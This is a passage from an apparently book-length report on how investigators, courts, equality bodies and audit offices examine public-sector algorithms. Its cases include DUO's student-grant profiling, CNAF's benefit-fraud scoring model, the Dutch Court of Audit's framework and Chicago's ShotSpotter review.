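Two weeks earlier, a court in Overijssel had gone further. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education ministry, explains that the court ruled the evidence against one student had been obtained unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had led DUO to select that student. DUO therefore could not use the evidence, regardless of what it proved. That November the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023.

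In April 2026 the minister also accepted that the state was liable for damages. Ministerie van OCW (2026) sets out the offers:

- About 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500.
- About 10,000 people who had to repay money or pay a fine will be offered €2,000 plus interest. They can instead ask for an individual assessment.
- Up to 4,000 people visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 have to come forward themselves, because DUO has no accurate record of them.

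The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who did live with their parents. Larger random samples and a request to the statistics office in 2012 would have cost far less.

### Evidence from outside Facebook

The investigators of DUO had records of everyone the system had scored. The campaign group Global Witness had no such access to Facebook, so it created its own test cases. It bought advertisements for real jobs in several countries and asked Facebook to show them to adults, without specifying men or women. Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the sex of the people who had seen each advertisement.

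In the Netherlands, Facebook showed an advertisement for a receptionist almost entirely to women and one for a mechanic overwhelmingly to men. Comparing two jobs makes the test much stronger. If more women than men used Facebook, that could help explain who saw the receptionist advertisement, but it would make the mechanic advertisement's audience harder to explain.

Equality bodies in two countries relied on these tests in 2025. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in how it distributed job advertisements. In October France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who also handles discrimination complaints, found indirect discrimination in Facebook's job advertising. Neither decision was binding, and neither body had to read Facebook's code. Under European equality law, a complainant has to present facts that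 suggest discrimination, and the other side must then disprove or justify it. An equality body with few technical staff can therefore make good use of a simple outside test, because the company has the data to rebut it.

The tests used only a handful of advertisements, so they cannot show how large the effect is across all the jobs on Facebook. They also cannot show whether the effect came from what the algorithm learned from users' past clicks or from something else. Nor can they show how many women would have applied for the mechanic's job if they had seen it advertised.

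### From a disparity to a finding of discrimination

A discrimination case usually starts with a large difference in selection rates. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains that European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is based on a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Intent is irrelevant to indirect discrimination, but the practice is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

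DUO's aim was legitimate, but its means were not justified. In the random samples, Algorithm Audit found no consistent relationship between misuse and either age or type of education. Some distances from the parents' home, including less than a kilometre, were significantly related to misuse. A profile based only on distance would therefore have been easier to defend, even though it would still have selected more students of non-European origin.

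Some disparities fall outside equality law. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the minister pointed out that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover type of education. Vocational students therefore had no claim under that act merely because DUO had singled them out for their type of education. The minister still considered the criterion unjustified because it predicted misuse poorly.

Investigators also have to choose which measure to equalise across groups. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that computer scientists have developed many measures over the past decade. These often conflict. If group A's true error rate is 4% and group B's is 1%, equal selection rates mean checking many more people in group B than in group A for each error found. Equal hit rates could require checking group A far more often, exposing more of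 its honest members to checks.

The most useful single measure for home visits is probably the chance of a visit that finds nothing, because it reflects the burden on people who have done nothing wrong. DUO's disparity on that measure was 3.0, which is still very large. The 80% rule is simpler, but European law has no equivalent threshold, and the rule doesn't account for how common misuse is in each group.

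Poor data can also distort any of these measures. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, and found that removing or anonymising parts of individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase the error in the auditor's estimates. Totals computed from complete records, as in the DUO audit, avoid much of this problem, but the auditor has to decide in advance what to ask for. Algorithm Audit requested figures for 1,401 groups and could not follow up any surprising result by looking at individual students' records.

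### The argument over stopping

In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body, urged the government to suspend data-driven profiling in fraud and criminal law enforcement until safeguards were in place. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the commission argued that people often don't know that the government is profiling them or which criteria it uses. It wanted the government to show that profiling works and does no harm. It conceded that a halt would significantly affect the agencies that depend on profiling. In *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), Amnesty International had called for strict regulation after the DUO case.

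The DUO audit provides some of the best evidence in favour of profiling. Risk-based checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, against less than 4% in the random samples. DUO would need about 27 random visits to find one case of misuse, compared with fewer than three under the old risk-based process. Random selection shares the burden equally, but it sends inspectors to many more students who have done nothing wrong for every case it finds. Algorithm Audit called profiling effective and noted that the Netherlands' highest court for social security cases allows it if the distinctions it draws are suitable, necessary and proportionate.

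The comparison somewhat overstates how well the profile works. It measures the whole process, including manual selection, so nobody knows how much the three criteria contributed. Some of the confirmed cases may also have rested on weak evidence. But these problems probably do not account for the whole tenfold difference, and an indefinite ban would give up a real benefit.

A temporary halt is easier to defend when nobody has measured a system's effects, as was the case with DUO's system for 11 years. DUO switched to random checks in 2023. If it keeps some random checks when it introduces a new profile, and checks enough students from each group, it will eventually have the error rates that the auditors lacked.

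## Obtaining source code and documentation

DUO's criteria were public for years before anyone measured whom they selected. In France, campaigners first had to obtain the formula. They suspected that the national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), was singling out poor households for checks, and in 2022 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked to see how the fund chose whom to check. In January 2026 the fund published the code of its newest model, which shows how it calculates a score but not which households its inspectors visit.

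### How the score works

CNAF pays benefits to 13.8 million households through its local offices. Every month it gives each household a score between 0 and 1, and inspectors receive a list of files ranked by score to help them choose whom to check. According to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English, the score reflects the probability that the household has been overpaid.

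The fund sets out the current model in CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each characteristic a positive or negative coefficient. The program adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts this raw score as follows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw score)), where e is about 2.718

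A document from France's Assemblée nationale describes a version, probably from before 2018, with coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89. The program also added these up and converted the total to a number between 0 and 1. If this version used the same formula, a characteristic with a coefficient of 0.89 would have raised the score of a household with a raw score of −1.0 from 0.27 to 0.47, but that of a household with a raw score of −3.0 only from 0.05 to 0.11. The effect of a coefficient therefore depends on the household's other characteristics.

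CNAF mostly publishes odds ratios instead of coefficients. The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which a characteristic multiplies them. The highest ratio in the new model is 2.9. It applies, for example, to households that have repeatedly lowered the income on their pre-filled declarations by more than €150 a month on average, if no specialist has checked the corrections.

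Minutes from CNAF's ethics committee wrongly describe this as multiplying the risk by 2.9. A household at 0.10 would rise to 0.24, and one at 0.50 would rise to 0.74. Multiplying 0.50 by 2.9 would give a probability of 1.45, which is impossible. An investigator who took the fund's wording literally would overstate the effect of every characteristic that raises the score.

The model looks for overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, whether or not the household meant to deceive anyone. CNAF built it from checks on 12,000 randomly chosen households, of which 18% had such an overpayment. Random selection is a strength because it kept inspectors' suspicions from shaping the sample, whereas they may have shaped DUO's data. CNAF also keeps the formula fixed for several years, so the results of checks the model prompts don't feed back into it.

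### What French law lets people see

French law gives people fairly broad access to public bodies' source code. In 2015 CADA, the commission that advises on disputes over official documents, treated the source code of a public body's software as an administrative document that people could request. Parliament wrote this into law in 2016. The same law requires a public body to tell people when it has used an algorithm to make a decision about them. If they ask, it must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and how it weighted those data in their case. Larger bodies must also publish the main rules of such algorithms.

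The exceptions matter a great deal for fraud detection, because a public body can withhold documents if their release would endanger public security or hamper the prevention of offences. The right to an explanation also applies only to individual decisions, and a score that moves someone up a list of possible checks may not count as one. CNAF has argued in court that such a score does not count as a decision under the GDPR's similar rule on automated decisions.

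In June 2018 France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, limited when an agency can base an administrative decision solely on an algorithm. If an agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone. The agency must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm treated a particular person. It therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

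This is much narrower than a ban on machine learning. An agency can train a model on past cases, examine the result and then freeze the formula, as CNAF does. But under the first limit, an agency that wants secrecy has to show that people make the decisions, which becomes harder the more closely those people follow the score.

University admissions had already tested these rules. Until 2017, a national system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) allocated places, using random draws for some oversubscribed courses. An association of secondary school pupils asked for the code, and CADA supported the request. In October 2016 the education ministry sent part of the code on paper, which made it hard to run. The following year the data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the ministry to stop making admission decisions by algorithm alone.

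The government published the code of APB's successor, Parcoursup, in May 2018. This was an improvement, but the central program mostly processed rankings that each course had drawn up. Some universities ranked applicants with their own formulas, which Parliament had exempted from the general disclosure rules to protect the confidentiality of teachers' deliberations. Applicants could ask about the criteria applied to their own files, but they couldn't learn from the published code why a course had ranked them as it did.

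A student union asked the University of the Antilles for its local formula for ranking applicants and won in a lower court in February 2019. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling in June because only applicants could obtain this information. In April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel accepted this restriction, but required each institution to publish its criteria and the extent to which it had used algorithms, though not its code, after admissions had finished. Disclosure at that stage is a reasonable protection for future applicants, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to challenge a ranking while places are still available.

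### How the CNAF code came out

La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked CNAF for every variable in the model, the thresholds that divided each variable into categories, and the coefficients or odds ratios. This was a good request because it specified what an outsider would need to recalculate a score, instead of leaving CNAF to decide what "the algorithm" meant.

The dispute went to CADA, and CNAF wrote to the commission in late 2022 to explain its position. La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for the versions used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, after what its *CAF* calls a battle of "many months". It published both in November 2023, with a technical analysis and scores for hypothetical typical households. Such examples show how a formula treats a given household, but not how many real households are like it.

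CNAF did not release the model it was using at the time, a 2018 version that local offices had used since late 2019. The 15 organisations that asked the Conseil d'État in October 2024 to end the scoring had never seen the formula they were challenging. They could use the older versions as evidence of how the fund built its models, but the fund could reply that it had since changed the variables.

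CNAF published its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later it filed a brief defending the secrecy of the model in dispute without mentioning the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*. La Quadrature du Net made a new request for the 2018 model on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its own brief. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists that model's variables and odds ratios, so its weights are no longer secret.

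### The reasons for secrecy and for targeting

The fund's main argument for secrecy was that fraudsters who knew the criteria could build false files around them. CGT Finances, a trade union, quotes a version of this argument in which the fund treats disclosure as a threat to public security. The argument has some merit, since a dishonest claimant who knows that the new model reacts to repeated corrections of more than €150 can keep their corrections smaller.

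But most of the other variables are hard to manipulate profitably. A claimant can't easily change a child's age, and giving up a benefit to lower the score would defeat the purpose of the fraud. CNAF published even the €150 threshold, so it evidently considered this risk acceptable. The argument is weaker still for the 2018 model, since nobody gains by adapting a file to a formula the fund no longer uses.

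The fund has better reasons for targeting. It has too few staff to check everyone thoroughly, and it estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. It therefore looks for overpayments. The six-month minimum is meant to avoid checks on errors that would have been corrected without one.

CNAF accepts that the model targets low-income households more than richer ones, because many benefits depend on income. It argues that households with no income would face more checks if it chose files at random or picked those with the largest payments. This is a fair point about the alternatives, but CNAF's choice of what the model should detect is still a policy decision. A quarter of the money that its checks correct is owed to recipients, and CNAF would inspect different people if the model were also designed to detect underpayments.

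### What the code leaves out

A list of weights can mislead a careful reader, because the characteristics of real households come in combinations. The fund's documents give the odds ratio for each characteristic and the share of sampled households with that characteristic that had a large, lasting overpayment:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Share with a large overpayment | Share in the comparison group |
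|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parent family (2018 model) | 1.7 | 18.7% | 6.6% of couples with children |
| Family allowances above €525 a month (2026 model) | 0.8 | 29% | 19% of households without these allowances |
| Declares maintenance payments (2026 model) | 1.9 | 28% | 7% of households to which the question doesn't apply |
| Declares that it receives no maintenance (2026 model) | 1.9 | 26% | 7% of households to which the question doesn't apply |

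For single parents, the difference between 18.7% and 6.6% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.3, nearly twice the ratio in the formula. The other variables account for the rest of the difference, so someone who looked only at the line for single parents would probably underestimate how much higher single parents' scores were.

The line for family allowances is easier to misread. Large allowances lower the score when everything else is equal, but households usually differ in other ways too. Families that receive them had overpayments more often than households without them, presumably because they also tend to have other characteristics that raise the risk. To find out whether the model selects these families more often, an investigator has to run it on real households and compare selection rates.

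The maintenance variable shows why an investigator should also read past a summary. CNAF's overview of the model lists maintenance payments as a factor that increases the risk, but the detailed table shows the same increase for households that declare no maintenance. The variable therefore probably identifies households that have to file quarterly income declarations, rather than penalising separated parents for receiving maintenance.

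CNAF excluded sex, nationality and address from the new model, and the statistical selection removed variables for disability benefits. But according to La Quadrature du Net's brief, an internal CNAF study found that families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were still over-represented among the highest scores.

Critics can also mix up versions of a formula. La Quadrature du Net (2026) listed disability benefits among the factors that increase a score, but the formula that CNAF had just published contains no such factor.

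Even the complete code doesn't contain the score at which a household gets a check. Inspectors start with the highest scores, so the threshold depends largely on how many checks each local office can carry out. In 2024 the model led to 166,000 checks, equivalent to about 1.2% of households. If an office hired more inspectors, it would start checking households with lower scores, even with the same code.

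The size of the programme is also easy to misjudge. CNAF points out that the model produces less than 1% of its checks, but 92% of those checks are automatic corrections based on data from other agencies, which are very different from home visits. By CNAF's own figures, the model accounts for 46% of home visits. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, a former director said in June 2022 that data mining was the leading source of files for checking. That statement and the figure of less than 1% can both be accurate, since they count different things.

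Inspectors can use information other than the list. They also plan home visits to reduce travel, and must leave a minimum interval between checks on the same household. The fund argued in court that this leaves the decision with people. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* reports, citing the fund's figures, that 37% of households with scores above 0.9 had not had a check within 12 months.

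The same figures also support the campaigners. The share checked rose from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for scores above 0.9. The campaigners object that the figures combine local offices with different thresholds, which could hide a much closer link between scores and checks within each office. They also cite minutes of the fund's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check nearly all of the top 1%. Inspectors clearly have some freedom, but a household near the top of the list has little reason to expect to benefit from it.

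In a study commissioned by CNAF, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to treat a high score as a presumption of fraud. The model was not designed to indicate fraud, and in 2024 only 7% of the checks it prompted ended in a finding of fraud. This misreading comes from training and habit, so an investigator has to interview inspectors and read their instructions to find it.

Documentation can also reveal faults that are very hard to see in code. CNAF built the 2018 model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it until January 2026. In the meantime, the government reformed an important in-work benefit, the housing benefits and the way people declared their income. A programmer could have confirmed that the formula ran correctly without noticing that it was based on an earlier benefits system.

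### The Defender of Rights and the pending case

In observations sent to the Conseil d'État on 3 October 2025, the Defender of Rights concluded that CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. In the Defender's view, CNAF therefore "had not demonstrated" that there was no indirect discrimination. The Defender also rejected CNAF's claim that a check has no significant effect on people, because checks intrude on private life and can make recipients feel like suspects.

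The Defender found that CNAF had failed to justify its system, not that it could never do so, so La Quadrature du Net went too far in writing that the opinion had "confirmed" serious discrimination. But if the burden of proof shifts to CNAF, that failure may be enough for it to lose in court. CNAF disputes that the burden shifts when associations sue without an identified victim. The campaigners cite several judgments of the EU's Court of Justice in which it did.

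The most useful document in the case may be CNAF's internal study rather than the source code. The fund's statisticians compared households in the top 5% of scores in 2024 with all recipients. In October 2025 the fund gave the study to its ethics committee, where some of the organisations suing the fund had seats. The organisations filed the study with the court in December, and the fund then told the court that it was not reliable or significant.

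The campaigners replied that the top 5% must include nearly everyone whom the model led inspectors to check. But inspectors could in principle choose a less skewed group from within that 5%. The study also contains better evidence. According to the campaigners, it covers people whom inspectors checked because of their scores in 2024, and most categories made up a similar share of those checks and of the top 5%. If that is right, the inspectors did little to correct the model's disparities.

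The campaigners expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December. One question is whether the score itself counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. CNAF's ethics working group warned in November 2025 of a "real risk" that a court would rule that it does if the score largely determined what inspectors did.

CNAF now plans to collect much of the evidence that the Defender found missing. It will measure how often inspectors check groups defined by characteristics such as sex, nationality and disability. It will also compare the model's results with those from random selection and from choosing the households that receive the most money. The second comparison is especially valuable because, if that simple rule found nearly as many large overpayments, the fund would struggle to argue that it needed a score based on family circumstances.

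### Public registers as evidence

Some governments publish algorithm registers, which briefly describe the systems they use. Investigators can learn from a register which systems exist, but the entries often omit information an investigation needs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register and found that they emphasised technical descriptions and efficiency but gave little information about staff discretion, training or uncertainty. The study did not examine the systems themselves, so an omission might conceal a serious problem or simply reflect a short form.

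*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality with eight participants, two of whom worked for a municipal ombudsman. The study looked closely at one entry, Avola, a program that applies the rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Avola is a set of fixed rules, so it should be one of the easier systems for an outsider to check.

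According to the register, the municipality had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the register did not include the results. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment from municipal staff. It mentioned "legal tests" done before the program went into use but did not describe them. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality had answered that they happened but were too marginal to quantify, though without a count it had no good basis for calling them marginal.

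The researchers then used real documents to work through a hypothetical complaint from a resident to the ombudsman about Avola. They concluded that the ombudsman could not use the existing documentation to scrutinise how the program applied the law, and so might be unable to answer the complaint. In a real investigation, the ombudsman could seek information beyond these documents, because the municipality must cooperate.

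The ombudsman's staff were sceptical of the register for another reason. One said it gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that their office cared more about how a system affected people than how it worked. That is a sensible priority for an ombudsman, but in a system like Avola the two are hard to separate. If an eligibility rule is coded incorrectly, every caseworker who trusts the program may refuse the same kind of applicant.

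The ombudsman could ask for the rules as the program applies them, the legal provision behind each rule, and the test cases with their expected results. A welfare lawyer could then check a few dozen of Avola's results by hand. The office would also need the cases in which caseworkers overruled the program, since quality assurance staff check whether those decisions are justified. If caseworkers almost never overrule it, the register's assurance that a person makes the final decision means little.

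## How audit offices and inspectors general turned audits into a repeatable test

An audit office can settle its questions in advance, while an ombudsman who receives a complaint about a program like Avola has to work out what to ask. The audit office publishes a standard, chooses which systems to examine and asks the same questions about each, so it can compare agencies. Because it doesn't need a complaint, it can also examine a system before anyone has noticed harm. The weakness is that an auditor may get through every question without looking at anyone's case, whereas an investigator who starts from a complaint, like the one about Mr D's cancelled visa, already has a wrong result to explain.

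### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit published one of the best-documented standards in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) is an audit office and issues no rulings. It wrote the standard because it could find no practical tool that covered the whole subject.

The auditors began by asking ministries for their most important algorithms that make predictions or recommend actions. The ministries listed 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its algorithms. In September 2020 the auditors and three government bodies brought together about 30 experts to define terms such as "transparency", but the group decided that a single definition of each was unrealistic.

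The auditors based their questions on privacy law, existing standards for managing and securing IT, ethics guidelines and the scientific literature on machine learning. This was sensible because it made it harder for an agency to complain that the auditors had invented new duties. They wrote about 60 questions under four headings. Ethics is a fifth heading, but its principles apply across the other four.

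| Heading | Example of a question, paraphrased | What a bad answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency documented its arrangements with outside suppliers? | Only the supplier can explain the system |
| Model and data | Does the agency regularly update the model to match current law? | The software applies rules that parliament has changed |
| Privacy | Does the agency limit the personal data it uses? | The agency holds data it has no reason to keep |
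| IT general controls | Does the agency change access rights when an employee leaves? | Former staff could still alter the program |

The question about current law could have exposed the missing step in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework if whoever answered it had checked the software against the amended statute.

The auditors tested the framework on three working algorithms: a decision tree that recommended which citizens' applications to check, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and facial recognition that controlled access to a site or building. All three more or less met the privacy requirements, but two of the owners could not prove they had the IT risks under control. Where an outside company managed the algorithm, officials assumed the company had proper controls but could not produce the evidence, at least not quickly.

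### The audit of nine algorithms

In May 2022 the office published its first full audit using the framework. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) ("Algorithms tested") describes the method:

1. Choose algorithms that are in use, have a large effect on people or businesses, and seem likely to be poorly managed.
2. Ask each agency to explain and document how it limits every risk in the framework.
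3. Have at least two auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective.
4. Show the ratings to the agency, consider its comments and any new documents, and rate the safeguards again.
5. Rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard means high risk unless the context or another measure reduces it.
6. Fail the algorithm if the remaining risk is high on any of the most important points.

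Six of the nine failed.

| What the algorithm helps to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a person is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Send traffic fines to the right person | Passed |
| Alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed |
| Assess claims for Covid-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Assess claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
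| Assess claims for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points, including the lack of a bias check |
| Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points, including outsourcing |
| Check the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points, including outsourcing |

The passport photo algorithm is the most worrying of the nine. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced it without a clear agreement about how it should work. The office didn't know which characteristics the algorithm used, couldn't check whether it still worked properly, and would not have known if it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

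Six of the nine algorithms failed, but the auditors chose ones they considered risky, so, as they acknowledged, the result can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the government. The scoring also treats very different problems alike. A pension program fails if the agency can't show who has access to it, just as a crime forecast does if nobody has checked it for bias, though the missing bias check is much more likely to mean that the system treats some people unfairly.

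A pass is also easy to misread, because the auditors relied on documents, interviews and what agencies showed them during those interviews. They found that most of the agencies did not check for bias, and concluded that they could not rule it out. The auditors did not calculate selection rates themselves, although Statistics Netherlands later did so for student grants. They also could not say whether the Covid-19 scheme had paid the right businesses, because the agency had never analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted.

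In response, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the agencies' own IT and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms, and was satisfied with their assurances. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the justice minister made the police's one good argument, that the auditors had tested the crime forecasts against the GDPR although a separate law governs police data. A standard meant for every agency can easily contain the wrong legal test for one of them. But this argument concerns the privacy questions and doesn't explain why the police had not checked for bias in a system that learned from past crime data, which partly reflect where officers had looked.

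### Counting systems and returning to the police

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit moved from examining a few systems closely to counting as many as it could. For its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They were still experimenting with 167 and had abandoned 141. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, puts the number in use at 120. The office asked for different things in its two surveys, so the increase from 86 algorithms to 433 AI systems is not a growth rate.

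The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because they had never set any goals. The public algorithm register listed only 5% of the systems. But about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on the public.

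Like the New South Wales survey, the count relied on what organisations reported about themselves. Most labelled their systems "minimal risk", but they had an incentive to choose a low label because high-risk systems have to meet extra conditions under the EU's AI law. In a presentation of the results, van Noordt (2024) quoted an organisation that had sorted its systems by a rule of thumb and expected to reclassify some when it did "the actual classification".

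The auditors returned to the police in May 2026. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers iTrechter, a police system that applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. Members of parliament then asked for how many profiles the police had not adequately justified their use of personal data, and whether the police had explained why they could not let the auditors see how iTrechter was secured. An auditor can report such a refusal as a finding, but then cannot answer many of the framework's questions about IT controls.

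### Two examinations of Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a model to predict welfare fraud among roughly 30,000 benefit recipients. The city's audit office and a group of journalists both examined the model, with very different levels of access.

In April 2021, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), an exploratory study of whether the city used algorithms ethically. According to the journal Compact, the auditors warned that the model might be using characteristics such as gender and area of residence. They could examine how the city managed the model because they could question officials and read internal documents. They warned of a risk of bias but did not measure how much any characteristic changed a person's score.

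When a member of parliament asked about local governments' algorithms, the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for investigating their own systems. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published results from their own runs of the model. Through freedom-of-information requests and persistence, the journalists had obtained the model, its list of 315 input variables and data on more than 12,000 people whom the city had investigated. The model combined 500 decision trees, so unlike the French family benefits fund's score, it had no short list of weights to read. The journalists instead changed one characteristic of a hypothetical person at a time and recalculated the score. Characteristics that could raise it included being a woman, having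 children and speaking poor Dutch.

The journalists could therefore demonstrate what the auditors had only warned about. But they had no power to question officials. Their data also covered people the city had already investigated, who may differ from other recipients, so their test was better evidence of how the model treated a given person than of how many people it had singled out across the city.

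The audit was less conclusive, but it came two years earlier, while the city could still act on it. If the auditors had also run the model, which they were much better placed to obtain, the city would have known in 2021 whom it had been disadvantaging.

### A shared guide, and audits in Britain and Australia

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had already described how to run such tests in *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020. The guide covers a model's data, development and everyday use, and lists the risks and the evidence to request at each stage. Auditors can start with the documentation and then read the code. For an important system, they can rerun or retrain the model to see whether they get the same results as its owner. Rerunning or retraining a model requires people who can program and know statistics,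 so an office without them may be limited to reviewing documents.

The UK's National Audit Office has used its annual audit of the welfare department's accounts to follow one set of models. The department uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. In 2023 it was also piloting models for other kinds of fraud, such as undeclared savings. That year, the auditors reported that the department had limited ability to test whether its models treated protected groups unfairly, partly because many claimants didn't answer optional questions about themselves.

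The department later carried out a fairness analysis of the advances model. In a version that campaigners obtained in 2024, the department acknowledged a statistically significant disparity in outcomes, including by age and nationality. The public record doesn't show how far the auditors' criticism prompted that analysis. But an annual audit has an advantage over a single investigation, because the auditors return the next year to ask what the department has done.

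The Australian National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that the tax office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective. The tax office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its models in use. This was a governance audit, and the figure does not show that any taxpayer received a wrong decision.

The audit office has also listed the aged care assessment system as a possible future audit. It would be a good choice because the government has awarded $1.5 billion in contracts for the assessments, and about 113,000 people were waiting for one in October 2025. But the proposed audit would examine how the government implemented and delivered the system. Unless the auditors also compare the algorithm's results with clinicians' judgements, they will leave open the same question the Commonwealth Ombudsman did.

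### Inspectors general in the United States

Few American inspectors general have the resources to develop their own standard for AI. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, published one that they can all use. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each it lists good practices, questions to ask and procedures for auditors. Its emphasis on performance and monitoring is useful because auditors who follow it have to ask for results as well as policies.

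The GAO has also checked whether agencies know what AI they have. Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules* reports that the GAO reviewed 23 agencies, checking among other things whether their reporting was complete and accurate, and made 35 recommendations. The task has since grown, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that agencies designated as high-impact.

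In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported on ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to apparent gunfire. The office compared 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 with police records of what officers found. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of those alerts, or about 9%.

Alerts seldom led to documented evidence of a gun crime, which is highly relevant to whether the city should pay for the system. The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, since someone may have fired a gun and left before the police arrived, or officers may have kept poor records. The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. Testing the microphones' accuracy could not have revealed this use of the alerts.

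In March 2019 the inspector general for the Los Angeles police reviewed a programme that gave people points to identify "chronic offenders". The inspector general found that 44% of the people listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and that police divisions applied the criteria differently. The department ended the programme the following month. The review also examined PredPol, software that forecast where crime would happen, but the available data were too poor to show whether it reduced crime.

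Both inspectors general used records that the police had kept for other purposes to compare what the technology was supposed to do with what happened, and neither had to read source code.

### Paperwork as evidence

Most of the questions in the Dutch framework ask whether an agency has decided, checked or recorded something. One objection is that this rewards agencies for producing documents. Caputo describes a similar problem in American administrative law, where courts that could not easily judge expert decisions came to rely on procedure, and agencies responded with "defensive documentation". In one case, changing a single number in an air pollution standard took three years and required a 200-page preamble.

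Record-keeping requirements can also change how people work. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist the practices these requirements impose.

Missing paperwork is often evidence in itself, because an agency without the document tends to lack the knowledge as well. The Dutch identity office had no proper agreement with its supplier and did not know how its own algorithm judged a photograph. Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* describes a similar gap at the US Department of Homeland Security. The GAO found that the department had no policy for assessing bias across all its monitoring technology, and that its law enforcement agencies could decide for themselves whether to consult its civil rights office.

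An agency that has never tested for bias probably doesn't know whom its system disadvantages, but a completed test is much weaker evidence that the system is fair, because the agency chose what to measure and how. Robodebt had a clear purpose, a business case and written business rules, so the agency running it could have given acceptable answers to many of the Dutch questions.

The distinction would matter more under Caputo's proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. Caputo expects this to reduce the total burden, because one audit can support many decisions. That seems plausible, but a court that accepted a file of completed forms as an audit would be deferring to the agency's description of itself.

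Auditors can make a checklist harder to satisfy on paper by asking for records of what a system did. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish these records *from* a system, such as logs, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and manuals. The Dutch audit relied mostly on records about systems, while Chicago's inspector general used records of individual alerts and what officers found. An office with few technical staff could ask the standard questions about every system and then trace real cases through two or three of them. At least one of those should be a system that passed, because otherwise agencies will learn that good paperwork keeps auditors away from the data.

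## Hiring, borrowing and sharing technical experts

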